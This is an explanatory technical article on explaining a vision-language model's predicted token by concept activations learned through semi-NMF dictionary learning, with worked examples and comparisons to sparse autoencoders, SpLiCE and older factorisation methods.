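# Explaining a vision-language model's predicted token by its most active concepts

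## What does it mean to explain a predicted token by the concepts behind it?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and writes text, such as a caption or an answer to a question. It writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. A concept-based explanation describes what the model represents internally when it writes a particular token. This internal state is a vector, a list of several thousand numbers that nobody can read directly. The method approximates it as a weighted sum of other vectors, learned from data, that people can interpret more easily. The explanation consists of the vectors with the largest weights.

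*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method for vision-language models and called it CoX-LMM. In one example, the model writes "dog" about a photograph, and the explanation consists of three concepts, roughly "long hair", "small or puppy-like" and "black and white". Each concept comes with a number for how active it is, a few other images in which it is strong, and a few associated words.

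Nobody specified hair or size in advance. The three concepts come from a dictionary of 20 that Parekh and colleagues learned for the token "dog" alone. Others in the dictionary correspond to brown dogs, dogs playing or running, dogs pictured with a cat, and hot dogs, which share the token. The three concepts therefore mostly describe how the model's state for this image compares with its state for other images where it also predicted "dog". They are not well suited to explaining why the model predicted "dog" and not "cat", because the dictionary was learned without any "cat" representations.

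### From image to word

These models have three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into vectors. A connector, usually a much smaller network, converts those vectors into visual tokens, which are vectors the language model can take as input. The language model then processes the visual tokens, followed by the text so far, and predicts the next token.

Parekh and colleagues ran most of their experiments on DePALM, a captioning model. Its encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and its language model is Meta's OPT-6.7B. DePALM's developers left both unchanged and trained only the connector, which compresses each image into 10 visual tokens. Parekh and colleagues repeated the experiments on LLaVA, a popular open model that uses 576 visual tokens, one for each patch in a 24 by 24 grid. Each of LLaVA's visual tokens therefore corresponds to a place in the image, while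 DePALM's compressed tokens have no such simple correspondence.

The language model is a stack of layers (32 in OPT-6.7B). Each position in the sequence, whether it holds a visual or a text token, has its own vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the position's original embedding (the input token's vector) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer adds the output of attention, which moves information between positions, and then the output of a small feedforward network, which works on each position separately.

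Information from the image reaches the caption through attention. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Because the visual tokens come before the text, information can pass from the image to the text but not back.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the newest position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The model then converts the logits into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token.

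### Which vector the list describes

The method explains the vector that predicts a token, which is easy to confuse with the vector at the token's own position. Suppose the model is writing the caption "a small dog". Once it has written "a small", the newest position has "small" as its input. The layers process the vector at that position, and the model predicts "dog" from the result, so this is the vector the method explains. The model then feeds "dog" back in as the next input, which creates a new position whose vector predicts the token after "dog".

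So in papers in this area, the representation of "dog" means the state from which the model predicts the word, not the state it builds after reading it. The state used for prediction has already drawn on the image, through attention, and on the caption so far. In the invented example, a concept for small dogs could be active because the dog looks small, because the model has just written "small", or both, and the list of concepts alone doesn't show which.

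If the target token occurs more than once in the caption, Parekh and colleagues use the first occurrence. If the word consists of several tokens, as "traffic light" does, they use the state for the last one. In the main experiments, the vector has 4,096 numbers and comes from layer 31, the final layer before the unembedding. They use the residual stream rather than the output of a single attention or feedforward block because the stream accumulates the results of all the layers up to that point.

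Parekh and colleagues also ran a small test on the visual tokens, looking for positions in the image part of the sequence that would decode to "dog". Several of the concepts they found there resembled the ones from the text positions. Since visual tokens never receive information from the text, this suggests that the language model forms some of these concepts while processing the image and then passes them to the position that predicts the word. The researchers compared the concepts by eye and offer this explanation only as a possibility.

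### Concept vectors, activations and the residual

A concept vector is a direction in the same 4,096-dimensional space as the representation. The set of concept vectors is the concept dictionary. To explain a new image, the method keeps the dictionary fixed and looks for weights, one per concept vector, that make the weighted sum come close to the representation:

z ≈ Uv

Here z is the representation, U is a matrix with the concept vectors as its columns, and v is the list of weights, called concept activations. As a made-up example, a particular "dog" state might be about 0.9 times the "long hair" vector, plus 0.6 times "small", plus 0.4 times "black and white", with little or no weight on the other seventeen. The most active concepts are the ones with the largest weights. The residual is z minus Uv, and is unrelated to the residual stream. A list of concepts doesn't describe what the residual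 contains, but the model still uses all of z.

The residual stream is the sum of what the layers added to it. The terms of the sum in Uv are instead directions that an algorithm selected to reconstruct many such vectors at once, and the model did not necessarily build its state from them. An activation measures neither the probability that the picture contains long hair nor how much long hair raised the logit of "dog". Parekh and colleagues say explicitly that they aim to interpret the representation, not the output. The algorithm also doesn't name the vectors, so "long hair" is a person's interpretation of the example images and words associated with one of them.

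### Heat maps and the model's own account

The more familiar way to explain a word about an image is a heat map over the pixels. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) describes one method, which passes each visual token's vector through the unembedding matrix, as if the model were about to write a word there, and records the target token's logit. The map can also reflect other words. In *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) show a map for "fork" that also lights up because of "plate", an earlier word in the caption, and they propose a way to subtract this interference. Even without interference, a map shows only location. If the dog lights up, the reason could be its coat, size or outline. A concept list is meant to identify the feature, but on its own it does not show where that feature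 is.

One could also ask the model to explain its answer, but the explanation is more generated text, which need not match whatever produced the answer. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, asked models what share of an object must be coloured before the object counts as that colour. In one case GPT-5-mini set the threshold at 50%, described a partly coloured apple as mostly white, and still called it red. Its answers contradicted its own rule in nearly 60% of cases involving objects with a strongly expected colour. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports that explanations from eight open models sometimes left out an object even though editing it out of the image shifted the prediction a lot. A concept list comes from the vector, so it doesn't rely on the model's explanation of its own answer.

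### From striped zebras to captions

The idea of a concept as a direction inside a network comes from work on image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) began with concepts chosen by the user, such as stripes. The user collects photos of striped things and a set of random photos, and runs both through the classifier. A simple linear classifier then learns to tell the two groups apart from the network's internal values, or activations, at some layer. The direction perpendicular to the boundary between the groups is the concept activation vector for "striped". For each zebra picture, the method checks whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score. The result is the fraction of zebra pictures for which it would, so it describes how the concept relates to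 the classifier's output across the whole class rather than for one picture.

A random set of images also yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores are inconsistent. This filters out meaningless concepts, but the method can still miss others because it only tests concepts that someone thought to include.

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, removed the need for users to propose concepts. Their method, ACE, cuts pictures of one class into segments at three levels of detail, feeds the segments through the network, and groups those that produce similar internal values. Each group is a concept, which ACE scores in much the same way as Kim and colleagues did. For basketball pictures, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and few users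 would probably have thought to test for jerseys. Ghorbani and colleagues looked through 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48.

A drawback of grouping is that each segment can belong to only one concept. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) replaced grouping with a factorisation that writes the network's values for an image crop as a sum of several concept vectors with weights of zero or more. Given a new picture, CRAFT keeps the concept vectors fixed and solves for the weights, which is close to what happened with the dog. In one example, a classifier labelled a photo of an astronaut on the Moon as a "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt, which is common in shovel pictures, and ski pants, which people wear when they clear snow. An ordinary heat map of the same picture does not show these concepts.

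A year later Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that ACE, CRAFT and several other methods all solve the dictionary learning problem, which is to find a set of vectors whose weighted sums rebuild the network's internal values as closely as possible. The methods differ in their constraints. ACE permits one concept per example, while CRAFT permits several but no negative values. The paper also separates finding the concepts from estimating how much each one matters to the output. The dog explanation does only the first, and ranks concepts by activation alone.

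Methods for explaining classifiers needed changes to work on models that write text. A classifier gives one answer per picture, but a captioning model produces a new vector at every position, so someone must first choose a token and a position. The vectors also contain negative numbers, which rules out CRAFT's factorisation. However, the concept vectors lie in the space of a language model, so its unembedding matrix can turn them into words, whereas users of classifiers had to rely on example images. Parekh and colleagues believed theirs was the first such effort on multimodal models of this size.

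In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, part of the same group (Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) maps a model's internal states to concepts to study how they shift when the model receives further training. Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary and use only a few of its entries at a time. *Through the LENS* (2026) lists applications of these networks to visual encoders and to the inside of multimodal models. It also argues that these methods can miss structure that is simple only within a small region of the space, because they share one fixed set of directions across all inputs.

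## How is the concept dictionary learned?

The 20 concepts for "dog" are learned from a few thousand photographs. Without changing the vision-language model, Parekh and colleagues record its internal state for each photograph at the point where it predicts "dog" and collect these states in a matrix. An algorithm then finds 20 vectors whose weighted sums approximate the states as closely as possible.

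### From photographs to a matrix

The photographs come from COCO, a public dataset of everyday scenes with five human-written captions per image. Parekh and colleagues run the model on the roughly 120,000 training images and keep those where both the model's caption and at least one human caption contain the target token. If the model's caption doesn't contain the token, there is no state to explain. Requiring the token in a human caption makes the concepts easier to interpret from example images, because nearly all the images kept for "dog" will show a dog, but it also removes cases where the model wrote "dog" by mistake.

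For "dog", 3,693 images remain. The other main test words have between 837 images ("baby") and 3,317 ("train"). The layer-31 vectors for the "dog" images form the columns of a 4,096 × 3,693 matrix Z.

Some experimental evidence supports using a deep layer. Parekh and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer for "dog" and "cat". The words they obtained for concepts in early layers fitted the example images no better than random words. The fit improved noticeably between layers 20 and 25.

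For a word of several tokens, such as "traffic light", the filter searches the human captions for the complete phrase. The state for the last token can combine information about both parts because the model has already generated the first part.

The recipe and settings are the same for DePALM and LLaVA, even though only LLaVA's developers trained the language model (Vicuna-7B) further on images and text. The method takes little compute for either model. For DePALM, the whole analysis of one word takes 10 to 15 minutes on a single graphics processor with about 3,000 images. For LLaVA, extracting the vectors takes about 90 minutes.

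### Splitting the matrix into concepts and activations

The next step is to approximate Z as a product of two much smaller matrices:

Z ≈ UV

U has 4,096 rows and 20 columns, and each column is a concept vector. V has 20 rows, one per concept, and 3,693 columns, one per image, so each entry is the activation of one concept for one image. Z contains about 15 million numbers, while U and V together contain about 156,000, so the product UV can only capture patterns that recur across many images.

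Many pairs of U and V are possible. Parekh and colleagues choose between them with a version of semi-NMF, short for semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. It solves this problem:

minimise ‖Z − UV‖² + λ × (sum of all activations in V)

subject to: every activation ≥ 0, and every concept vector has length ≤ 1

The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of Z and those of UV. Minimising this term alone would favour the 20 vectors that rebuild the states best, whether or not anyone could interpret them.

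The second term penalizes activation with strength λ (Parekh and colleagues use λ = 1). An activation stays at exactly zero unless raising it would reduce the squared error faster than it increases the penalty. This encourages explanations with few concepts, in keeping with the expectation that any one photograph contains only a few.

Activations cannot be negative, so a concept can be absent or present to some degree, but the algorithm cannot subtract it. If it could, it might describe a short-haired dog as having minus 0.8 of "long hair", which is harder to interpret than a list of the concepts that are present. The concept vectors can contain negative numbers, though, so two active concepts can partly cancel each other out.

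Without a limit on the length of concept vectors, the algorithm could make the penalty arbitrarily small without using fewer concepts. Doubling a concept vector and halving its activations leaves UV unchanged but halves that concept's contribution to the penalty. With the limit, every concept vector in use ends up with a length of exactly 1, since lengthening a shorter one and shrinking its activations would still lower the penalty. This also puts the activations of different concepts on the same scale.

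Parekh and colleagues compute the dictionary with scikit-learn, a standard Python library for machine learning. The documentation for *sklearn.decomposition.DictionaryLearning* gives an objective in which the squared error is multiplied by one half, so a penalty weight of 1 in the software corresponds to λ = 2 in the formula above. Anyone trying to reproduce a dictionary therefore needs to know which convention a reported λ follows.

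### Solving for one factor at a time

Finding the best U and V together is hard, but finding either one is fairly easy if the other stays fixed. Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, used this fact in the original algorithm for semi-NMF, which has no penalty or length limit. In the notation used here, it works as follows:

1. Sort the images into 20 groups with a clustering algorithm. Set each image's activation to 1 for its own group and 0 for the others, then add 0.2 to every activation.
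2. Keep V fixed and compute the best U by ordinary least squares, U = ZVᵀ(VVᵀ)⁻¹.
3. Keep U fixed and multiply each activation by a non-negative factor, using a formula that never increases the error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically about 100 times.

Multiplying by a non-negative factor keeps the activations non-negative. It also keeps an activation of exactly zero at zero, which is why the added 0.2 is useful. Ding and colleagues proved that neither step can increase the squared error, and that the activation step converges to a point that satisfies the standard necessary conditions for an optimum. The final dictionary may still not be the best one possible, and a different starting point can lead to a different result.

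Parekh and colleagues include the penalty and the length limit. They find the activations by coordinate descent, which adjusts one activation at a time while the others stay fixed. They later use the same procedure, with U fixed, to find the activations for a new image.

### Why not PCA, K-means or plain NMF?

Several older methods also write a matrix as a product UV, but with different constraints.

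| Method | Concept vectors | Activations | Explanation of one image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA | At right angles to each other | Any sign | Several concepts, some of them negative |
| K-means | Centres of groups of images | 1 for one concept, 0 for the rest | A single concept |
| NMF | Zero or positive entries only | Zero or positive | Several concepts, none negative |
| Semi-NMF | Entries of any sign | Zero or positive | Several concepts, none negative |

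Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most. Its concept vectors must be at right angles to each other, but there is no particular reason to expect "small" and "long hair" to be at right angles inside a language model. PCA's activations can also be negative, which causes the problem described above.

K-means sorts the images into groups and represents each image by the centre of its group. A photograph of a small, long-haired, black and white dog can belong to only one group, so K-means must either represent it by one of these features or have a separate group for the combination.

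Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), the method behind CRAFT, allows combinations of concepts but cannot reproduce the negative numbers in the residual stream, because the product UV has no negative entries when U and V have none.

Semi-NMF requires non-negative activations, as NMF does, but allows negative entries in the concept vectors. Ding and colleagues derived it from K-means, a factorisation in which each image has one activation of 1 and the rest are 0. They relaxed this rule to allow any non-negative activations. Every K-means solution also satisfies the looser rule, so the best semi-NMF solution is at least as accurate as the best K-means solution.

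Restricting activations to non-negative values could make the approximation worse. It made almost no difference in a small example by Ding and colleagues with seven data points and two concepts, where the error was 0.27944 for semi-NMF and 0.27940 for singular value decomposition, the unrestricted method that underlies PCA. However, those data points fell into two clear groups, and the restriction could increase the error more for thousands of states from a language model.

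Parekh and colleagues built dictionaries with PCA, K-means and semi-NMF. They chose semi-NMF for their main results because it gave the best balance between how well the concepts fit the images and how much they differ from each other.

### Why 20 concepts?

Researchers have to choose the number of concepts, K. Parekh and colleagues looked at how the squared error on the training images falls as K increases, for the words "dog", "bus", "train" and "cat". Twenty was generally the smallest number that cut the error by at least half compared with having no concepts, and they used 20 for every word.

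With no concepts, UV is zero and the error is the total squared size of the representations, so this rule allows up to half of that total to remain in the residual. Some of the residual may be irrelevant to the choice of token, but the rule measures only how well the dictionary rebuilds the vectors, not whether the model would predict the same token from the rebuilt vectors.

Parekh and colleagues also tried 10, 30 and 50 concepts for "dog" and "cat". The concepts matched the images about equally well at each size, though slightly worse with very small dictionaries. Larger dictionaries generally had less overlap between the words for different concepts. But they take more work to inspect, and the number of concepts, K, has to stay well below the number of images.

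### Sparse autoencoders

A dictionary can also cover many words at once. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which has two parts. The encoder turns a vector x into a list of activations f, and the decoder uses those activations to rebuild x:

f = σ(E(x − b))

x̂ = Df + b

E and D are matrices that the network learns, b is a learned offset, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The function σ is often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of D are the concept vectors, so D has the same role as U. The usual training loss is also familiar:

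‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the activations)

The TopK rule is an alternative that drops the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero, so researchers can choose the number of active concepts directly instead of adjusting λ to reach that number.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) also counts sparse autoencoders as dictionary learning. Unlike other dictionary learning methods, they must compute the activations with an encoder. Semi-NMF solves a small optimisation problem for each image, whereas an encoder computes the activations in a single pass, which makes it practical to process huge numbers of vectors. The dictionary can also contain more concepts than the vectors have dimensions, because only a few concepts are active at a time.

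*SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained dictionaries of 20,000 concepts on three open models (Qwen3-VL, Gemma-3 and LLaVA). Each vector activates six concepts. Training used about 500 million vectors, counting repeats, compared with 3,693 for "dog".

The first autoencoder's concepts are too numerous to navigate easily, so Zhao and colleagues added a second autoencoder to organise them. Its inputs are the first autoencoder's concept vectors instead of the vision-language model's states, which is possible because a concept vector has the same number of dimensions as the states it helps to rebuild. The second autoencoder has 10,000 higher-level concepts and rebuilds each lower-level concept from two of them. Each lower-level concept is then grouped under the higher-level concept it activates most. For example, "truck" and "jeep" both belong to "vehicle".

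Feeding the first autoencoder's activations into the second would be simpler, but the second would then have to encode every possible combination of six active concepts using only two. Zhao and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions and for a large enough dictionary, no such network can recover all the combinations accurately.

The two autoencoders are trained together, with a loss that adds the second one's error to the first's, so the higher level also influences which lower-level concepts emerge. This appears to help. On Qwen3-VL, the images behind the concepts in each group had an average similarity score of 0.78 out of 1 with the full method, compared with 0.63 when the second autoencoder could not influence the first and 0.70 when an ordinary clustering algorithm did the grouping. The score covers only groups with at least two members, which contained about 57% of the 20,000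 concepts.

Six concepts accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the Qwen3-VL vectors, but this figure isn't directly comparable to cutting the error in half with 20. Zhao and colleagues took their vectors for Qwen3-VL and Gemma-3 from the part of the model that processes the image, before the language model. They used the language model only for LLaVA, at layer 39. They also gave every model the same general request to describe the image, and did not select vectors by the word that came next. These results show that the approach works at scale on current models, but not how well six shared concepts would reconstruct the state from which a model predicts "dog".

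### Dictionaries made of known words

Semi-NMF and sparse autoencoders both produce vectors that someone has to interpret afterwards. Another option is to choose words first and use their vectors as the dictionary. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2024) does this for CLIP, whose separate image and text encoders produce vectors in a shared space.

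The vocabulary comes from the captions in LAION-400m, the dataset used to train most versions of CLIP. Bhalla and colleagues took the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases, after removing near-duplicates and phrases whose vectors were almost the same as the average of their two words' vectors. CLIP's text encoder turns each entry into a concept vector. For a given image, SpLiCE looks for a small set of non-negative weights that rebuild the image vector from the concept vectors. This is the same problem as semi-NMF with U fixed, and a typical solution uses 5 to 20 concepts.

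Building a CLIP image vector by adding positive amounts of text vectors does not work without an adjustment, because image and text vectors lie in separate narrow cones. Two vectors of the same kind tend to point in broadly similar directions, but an image vector and a text vector are often close to perpendicular. Adding positive amounts of text vectors always gives another vector in the text cone, so the sum can never equal an image vector.

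To fix this, Bhalla and colleagues subtract the average image vector from each image and the average word vector from each word, then rescale the resulting vectors to length 1. This removes what all images share and what all words share, leaving the differences within each group, which are easier to compare. When they skipped this step, results were worse on all three measures.

Allowing negative weights made the rebuilt vectors slightly more accurate, but the selected words matched human captions less well, since words with negative weights often referred to things that were not in the image. This supports semi-NMF's ban on negative weights, although the evidence comes from a different kind of model.

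SpLiCE's word lists keep much of the information that CLIP needs to classify images, but they don't rebuild CLIP's original vectors well. The vocabulary was often no better at this than a set of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues think this is because CLIP's vectors also contain information unrelated to meaning, which words cannot capture.

A fixed vocabulary can also lack the right words. Many ImageNet categories are animal species with names like "red-breasted merganser", and adding the category names to the vocabulary significantly improved classification. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) notes that when experts or language models write a concept list for a particular task, they usually don't consider the training data or the image encoder, so the list can miss ways in which the images vary or include distinctions that the encoder cannot make. A learned dictionary avoids this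 problem because it comes from the model's own vectors.

SpLiCE also differs from the dog method in that it explains a CLIP vector, which summarises a whole image. Its list of words is therefore the same whatever a captioning model writes about the image.

### One dictionary per word, or one for all?

The main advantage of a dictionary for a single word is detail. All 20 concepts in a "dog" dictionary can describe differences between "dog" images, whereas a dictionary that covers everything also needs concepts that separate dogs from tables and trucks. If only six concepts can be active at once, some of them may be these broader ones. A person can also look through 20 concepts in a few minutes, but not 20,000.

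The disadvantage is that the dictionaries for different words are unconnected. The one for "dog" has a concept for black dogs, and the one for "cat" might have a concept for black cats, but these would be separate vectors from separate calculations. Finding out whether the model represents "black" the same way for both animals would take the extra work of comparing them. Parekh and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest learning concepts that several tokens share.

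Shared dictionaries make such comparisons easier, because the same concept can be active for many words and images. They can also show whether a concept is visual, textual or multimodal. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), for example, uses sparse autoencoders to sort a vision-language model's concepts into these three groups.

Learning a dictionary for one word also requires many images in which the model predicts that word. COCO has thousands for "dog", but far fewer for less common objects. When Parekh and colleagues extended their tests to 30 more nouns, they considered only words with at least 40 test images. A shared dictionary can learn a concept like "striped" from every striped thing in the data and apply it to an animal that appears in only a few photographs.

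## How are an image's concept activations computed and the strongest ones chosen?

Learning a dictionary takes thousands of images, but applying it takes only one. The concept vectors stay fixed, so the only unknowns are the activations, which for "dog" are 20 numbers. Parekh and colleagues explain a new image in these steps:

1. Run the vision-language model on the image and let it write a caption.
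2. Find the first position from which it predicts the target token.
3. Take the layer-31 vector at that position. This is z.
4. Keep the dictionary U fixed and find the non-negative activations v that bring Uv close to z, with a penalty on their sum.
5. Sort the concepts by the absolute value of their activations and keep the top r. In the published figures, r is 3.
6. Normalise these activations and show them next to each concept's example images and words.

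No human caption has to contain the target token at this stage, unlike in the learning stage. The method can therefore be applied when the model writes "dog" about a wolf or a mop, but the listed concepts will still come from photographs that people also described with the word "dog".

### Solving for the activations

Step 4, the projection, solves this problem:

minimise ‖z − Uv‖² + λ × (sum of the activations in v)

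subject to: every activation ≥ 0

This is the formula for learning the dictionary, but with U fixed. That makes the problem convex, so if no small change to the activations improves the result, they are the best possible. There is also only one best v as long as no concept vector is a weighted sum of the others, which is very likely for 20 vectors in 4,096 dimensions. Two researchers with the same model, dictionary and λ should therefore get the same activations for the same image.

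Coordinate descent finds them by adjusting one activation at a time. Take concept k, and let e be the part of z that remains after subtracting the other concepts at their current activations. Since the concept vector u_k has length 1, the quantity to minimise is

‖e − v_k u_k‖² + λv_k = ‖e‖² − 2v_k(u_k · e) + v_k² + λv_k

plus the penalty on the other activations, which is constant for now. This is a parabola in v_k. Its slope is −2(u_k · e) + 2v_k + λ, which is zero when v_k = u_k · e − λ/2. If that value is negative, the best permitted activation is zero. The update is therefore

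v_k ← max(0, u_k · e − λ/2)

The algorithm computes a concept's activation by taking the dot product of the concept vector with whatever the other concepts leave unexplained, subtracting λ/2, and replacing a negative result with zero. It does this for each concept in turn and repeats the cycle until the activations stop changing.

Friedman, Hastie and colleagues (2007), in *Pathwise Coordinate Optimization*, derive the same kind of update for the lasso, a standard statistical method that uses the same penalty but allows negative weights. They also use a theorem by Tseng to explain why changing one weight at a time is guaranteed to reach the minimum if the error is smooth and convex and the penalty is a sum of convex terms, one for each weight. The penalty used here has this form, and the ban on negative activations also applies to each activation separately.

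Friedman and colleagues show why this condition matters with an example in which the penalty also depends on the differences between neighbouring weights. Two weights got stuck at −0.69, although the best value for both was −1.05, because changing either one alone made the result worse.

The computation is small. Writing out e gives

v_k ← max(0, u_k · z − Σ v_j(u_j · u_k) − λ/2)

where the sum runs over all the other concepts j. Each update needs only the dot products of the concept vectors with z and with each other, and the latter are the same for every image. For 20 concepts, that means 20 new dot products per image and 190 that can be stored. As for when to stop, the solver described in scikit-learn's *Linear Models* computes an upper bound on how far the current result is from the minimum, and finishes when this bound falls below a chosen tolerance.

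### A worked example

Real representations have too many dimensions to follow by hand, so here is an invented dictionary with three concepts in three dimensions:

- u₁ = (1, 0, 0), "brown"
- u₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), "long hair"
- u₃ = (0, 0, 1), "ball"

All three vectors have length 1. The "ball" vector is at right angles to the other two, and the "brown" and "long hair" vectors have a dot product of 0.6. The representation is z = (1.4, 1.6, 1.2) and λ is 1, so each update subtracts 0.5.

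The dot products with z are 1.4 for "brown", 2.12 for "long hair" and 1.2 for "ball". A list based on these numbers would put "long hair" first, "brown" second and "ball" third. Coordinate descent, starting from zero, gives a different result:

| Pass | Brown | Long hair | Ball |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.47 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.61 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.62 | 0.70 |

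Further passes change nothing, so the solution is v = (0, 1.62, 0.7). The list now has "long hair" first and "ball" second, and "brown" is no longer on it.

"Brown" gets zero because it overlaps with "long hair". At an activation of 1.62, "long hair" already supplies 1.62 × 0.6 = 0.972 of the 1.4 in the "brown" direction, and the remaining 0.428 is less than the 0.5 that the update subtracts. "Ball" overlaps with no other concept, so it reaches its final value in the first pass. Friedman and colleagues note that if none of the vectors overlapped, every weight would be its own dot product after the subtraction, and the cycle would not need to be repeated.

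The residual is z − Uv = (0.428, 0.304, 0.5). Its squared length is 0.53, about 9% of the squared length of z.

### When concepts overlap

A concept's activation can be zero even when the representation contains that property. Without the penalty, the solution to the example would be v = (0.2, 2, 1.2), which needs some "brown" to rebuild z exactly. Those activations have no squared error, but they add up to a penalty of 3.4. Leaving "brown" out gives a squared error of 0.53 and a penalty of 2.32, for a lower total of 2.85. The activation of "brown" is therefore zero because, given the other concepts, adding it would reduce the error by less than it would increase the penalty.

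This makes it risky to read the list as yes-or-no facts about the picture. If "long hair" is active and "brown" is not, the dog may still be brown, and the model may still represent its colour. The dictionary's "long hair" vector might already include some brown because many long-haired dogs in the training photographs were brown.

Overlap is probably common in real dictionaries. The representations used to learn a "dog" dictionary all come from just before the model writes "dog", so they are likely to have a lot in common. Parekh and colleagues use Semi-NMF without first subtracting the average representation, so some of the concept vectors have to reconstruct this common part, and those vectors will tend to point in similar directions.

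According to scikit-learn's documentation, the lasso is likely to pick one at random when several inputs are strongly correlated. The choice is deterministic once z and the dictionary are fixed, but it can depend on very small differences. If two concept vectors are nearly parallel, two almost identical photographs could have different top concepts.

The elastic net, a variant of the lasso, treats overlapping concepts differently because it also penalises the squares of the weights. Sharing weight between two similar concepts therefore incurs a smaller penalty than giving it all to one. In the example, adding half the sum of the squared activations to the objective changes the solution to about (0.2, 1, 0.47), which returns "brown" to the list even though the vector and the dictionary are unchanged.

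Semi-NMF allows negative entries in concept vectors, so two concepts can also point in partly opposite directions, and one active concept can then raise the activation of the other. Suppose a dictionary contains "brown" as before and "short hair" at (−0.6, 0.8, 0), and the representation is (0.3, 2.1, 0). The dot product of "brown" with the representation is only 0.3, too small to make "brown" active on its own. But the solution gives "brown" an activation of about 0.63, because it offsets part of the negative first coordinate that "short hair" contributes. "Brown" would therefore appear on the list mainly as a correction to "short hair".

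### How λ and r shape the list

The concepts a reader sees depend on the penalty weight λ, which determines which activations are zero, and on r, which sets how many of the remaining concepts appear.

In the first example, "brown" is active only while λ is below 0.64. "Ball" disappears when λ reaches 2.4, and "long hair" at 4.24, leaving an empty list. A larger λ gives a shorter list but a larger residual, and none of these values is the correct one.

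The penalty also shrinks the activations that remain. For example, it lowers the activation of "ball" from 1.2 to 0.7. Subtracting the same amount from every concept reduces the weak ones by a larger proportion, which exaggerates the relative differences between concepts. "Long hair" is 1.7 times as active as "ball" without the penalty and 2.3 times with it.

Because scikit-learn halves the error term, its update subtracts the full penalty weight instead of half of it. Its solver for the activations also divides the error by the number of dimensions, but *Dictionary learning*, the source code for this part of scikit-learn by Niculae, Varoquaux and Gramfort, divides the penalty by the same number to compensate. A penalty weight of 1 therefore subtracts 1 from each dot product, which gives v = (0, 1.12, 0.2) in the example. "Long hair" is now 5.6 times as active as "ball", and the residual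 grows from 9% to 34% of the squared length.

Anyone repeating the calculation can also go wrong because the software has separate settings for learning the dictionary and for applying it to new vectors. Before version 1.2, the penalty for new vectors defaulted to 1, regardless of the penalty chosen for learning. The default method for new vectors, orthogonal matching pursuit, doesn't support the ban on negative activations, so the software stops with an error if a user selects both.

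The effect of λ also depends on the length of z. If the vector in the example were twice as long but pointed in the same direction, "brown" would have an activation of 0.09. A fixed λ therefore removes more concepts from a short representation than from a long one with the same mixture. In SpLiCE, Bhalla and colleagues avoid this by rescaling every CLIP vector to length 1. Their formula has 2λ where the one above has λ, so their update subtracts λ itself, typically 0.2 to 0.3.

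The number of strongest concepts shown, r, differs between papers. Parekh and colleagues show three per image, but use only the strongest one in their main quantitative tests because some of the methods they compare assign only one. Bhalla and colleagues show seven in their examples, although the full solutions for those images have between 7 and 20. They cite earlier research suggesting that people understand explanations best when they contain fewer than 32 concepts, and that people describe an object with up to 20 properties. If so, readers could handle far more than three concepts, and perhaps every active concept in a dictionary of 20.

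A fixed r can also omit a concept that is nearly as active as the last one shown. If the four strongest activations were 0.9, 0.6, 0.41 and 0.40, a list of three would leave out the concept at 0.40. A fixed r can also be too large. In the example with the ball, only two concepts are active, so a third entry would have an activation of zero. A reader who sees only the list cannot tell whether a missing concept had an activation of zero or was the fourth strongest.

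### What normalised activations leave out

The numbers in the published figures are normalised, but Parekh and colleagues do not give the formula. Two common approaches are to divide by the largest activation, which would give "long hair" 1 and "ball" 0.43, and to divide by the sum, which would give 0.70 and 0.30. Either way, the numbers measure how active the concepts are relative to each other, not how much of the representation they explain.

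Suppose the example had a fourth dimension, where all three concept vectors are zero and z's coordinate is 5. The activations and their normalised values would stay the same, because the new coordinate adds nothing to any dot product. But the residual would make up 82% of the squared length of z instead of 9%. A reader who sees 0.70 and 0.30 might reasonably assume that the two concepts account for all of z, when they account for less than a fifth of its squared length.

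This is closer to the real situation than the three-dimensional version, since no combination of the 20 concept vectors can reach the other 4,076 dimensions. Up to half of the total squared error across the training images may remain, and the share for any one image can be higher or lower.

The residual includes more of the concepts already on the list, not only unknown material. The three vectors in the original example can rebuild any z exactly, so the 9% residual there comes entirely from the penalty. At the solution, the dot product of the residual with every active concept is exactly λ/2, here 0.5.

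Each list could easily include the residual's share of the squared length, ‖z − Uv‖² / ‖z‖². In scikit-learn's documentation, this ratio averages about 5% for a small artificial dataset. The ratio measures only the residual's size, and a small residual could still matter for the prediction.

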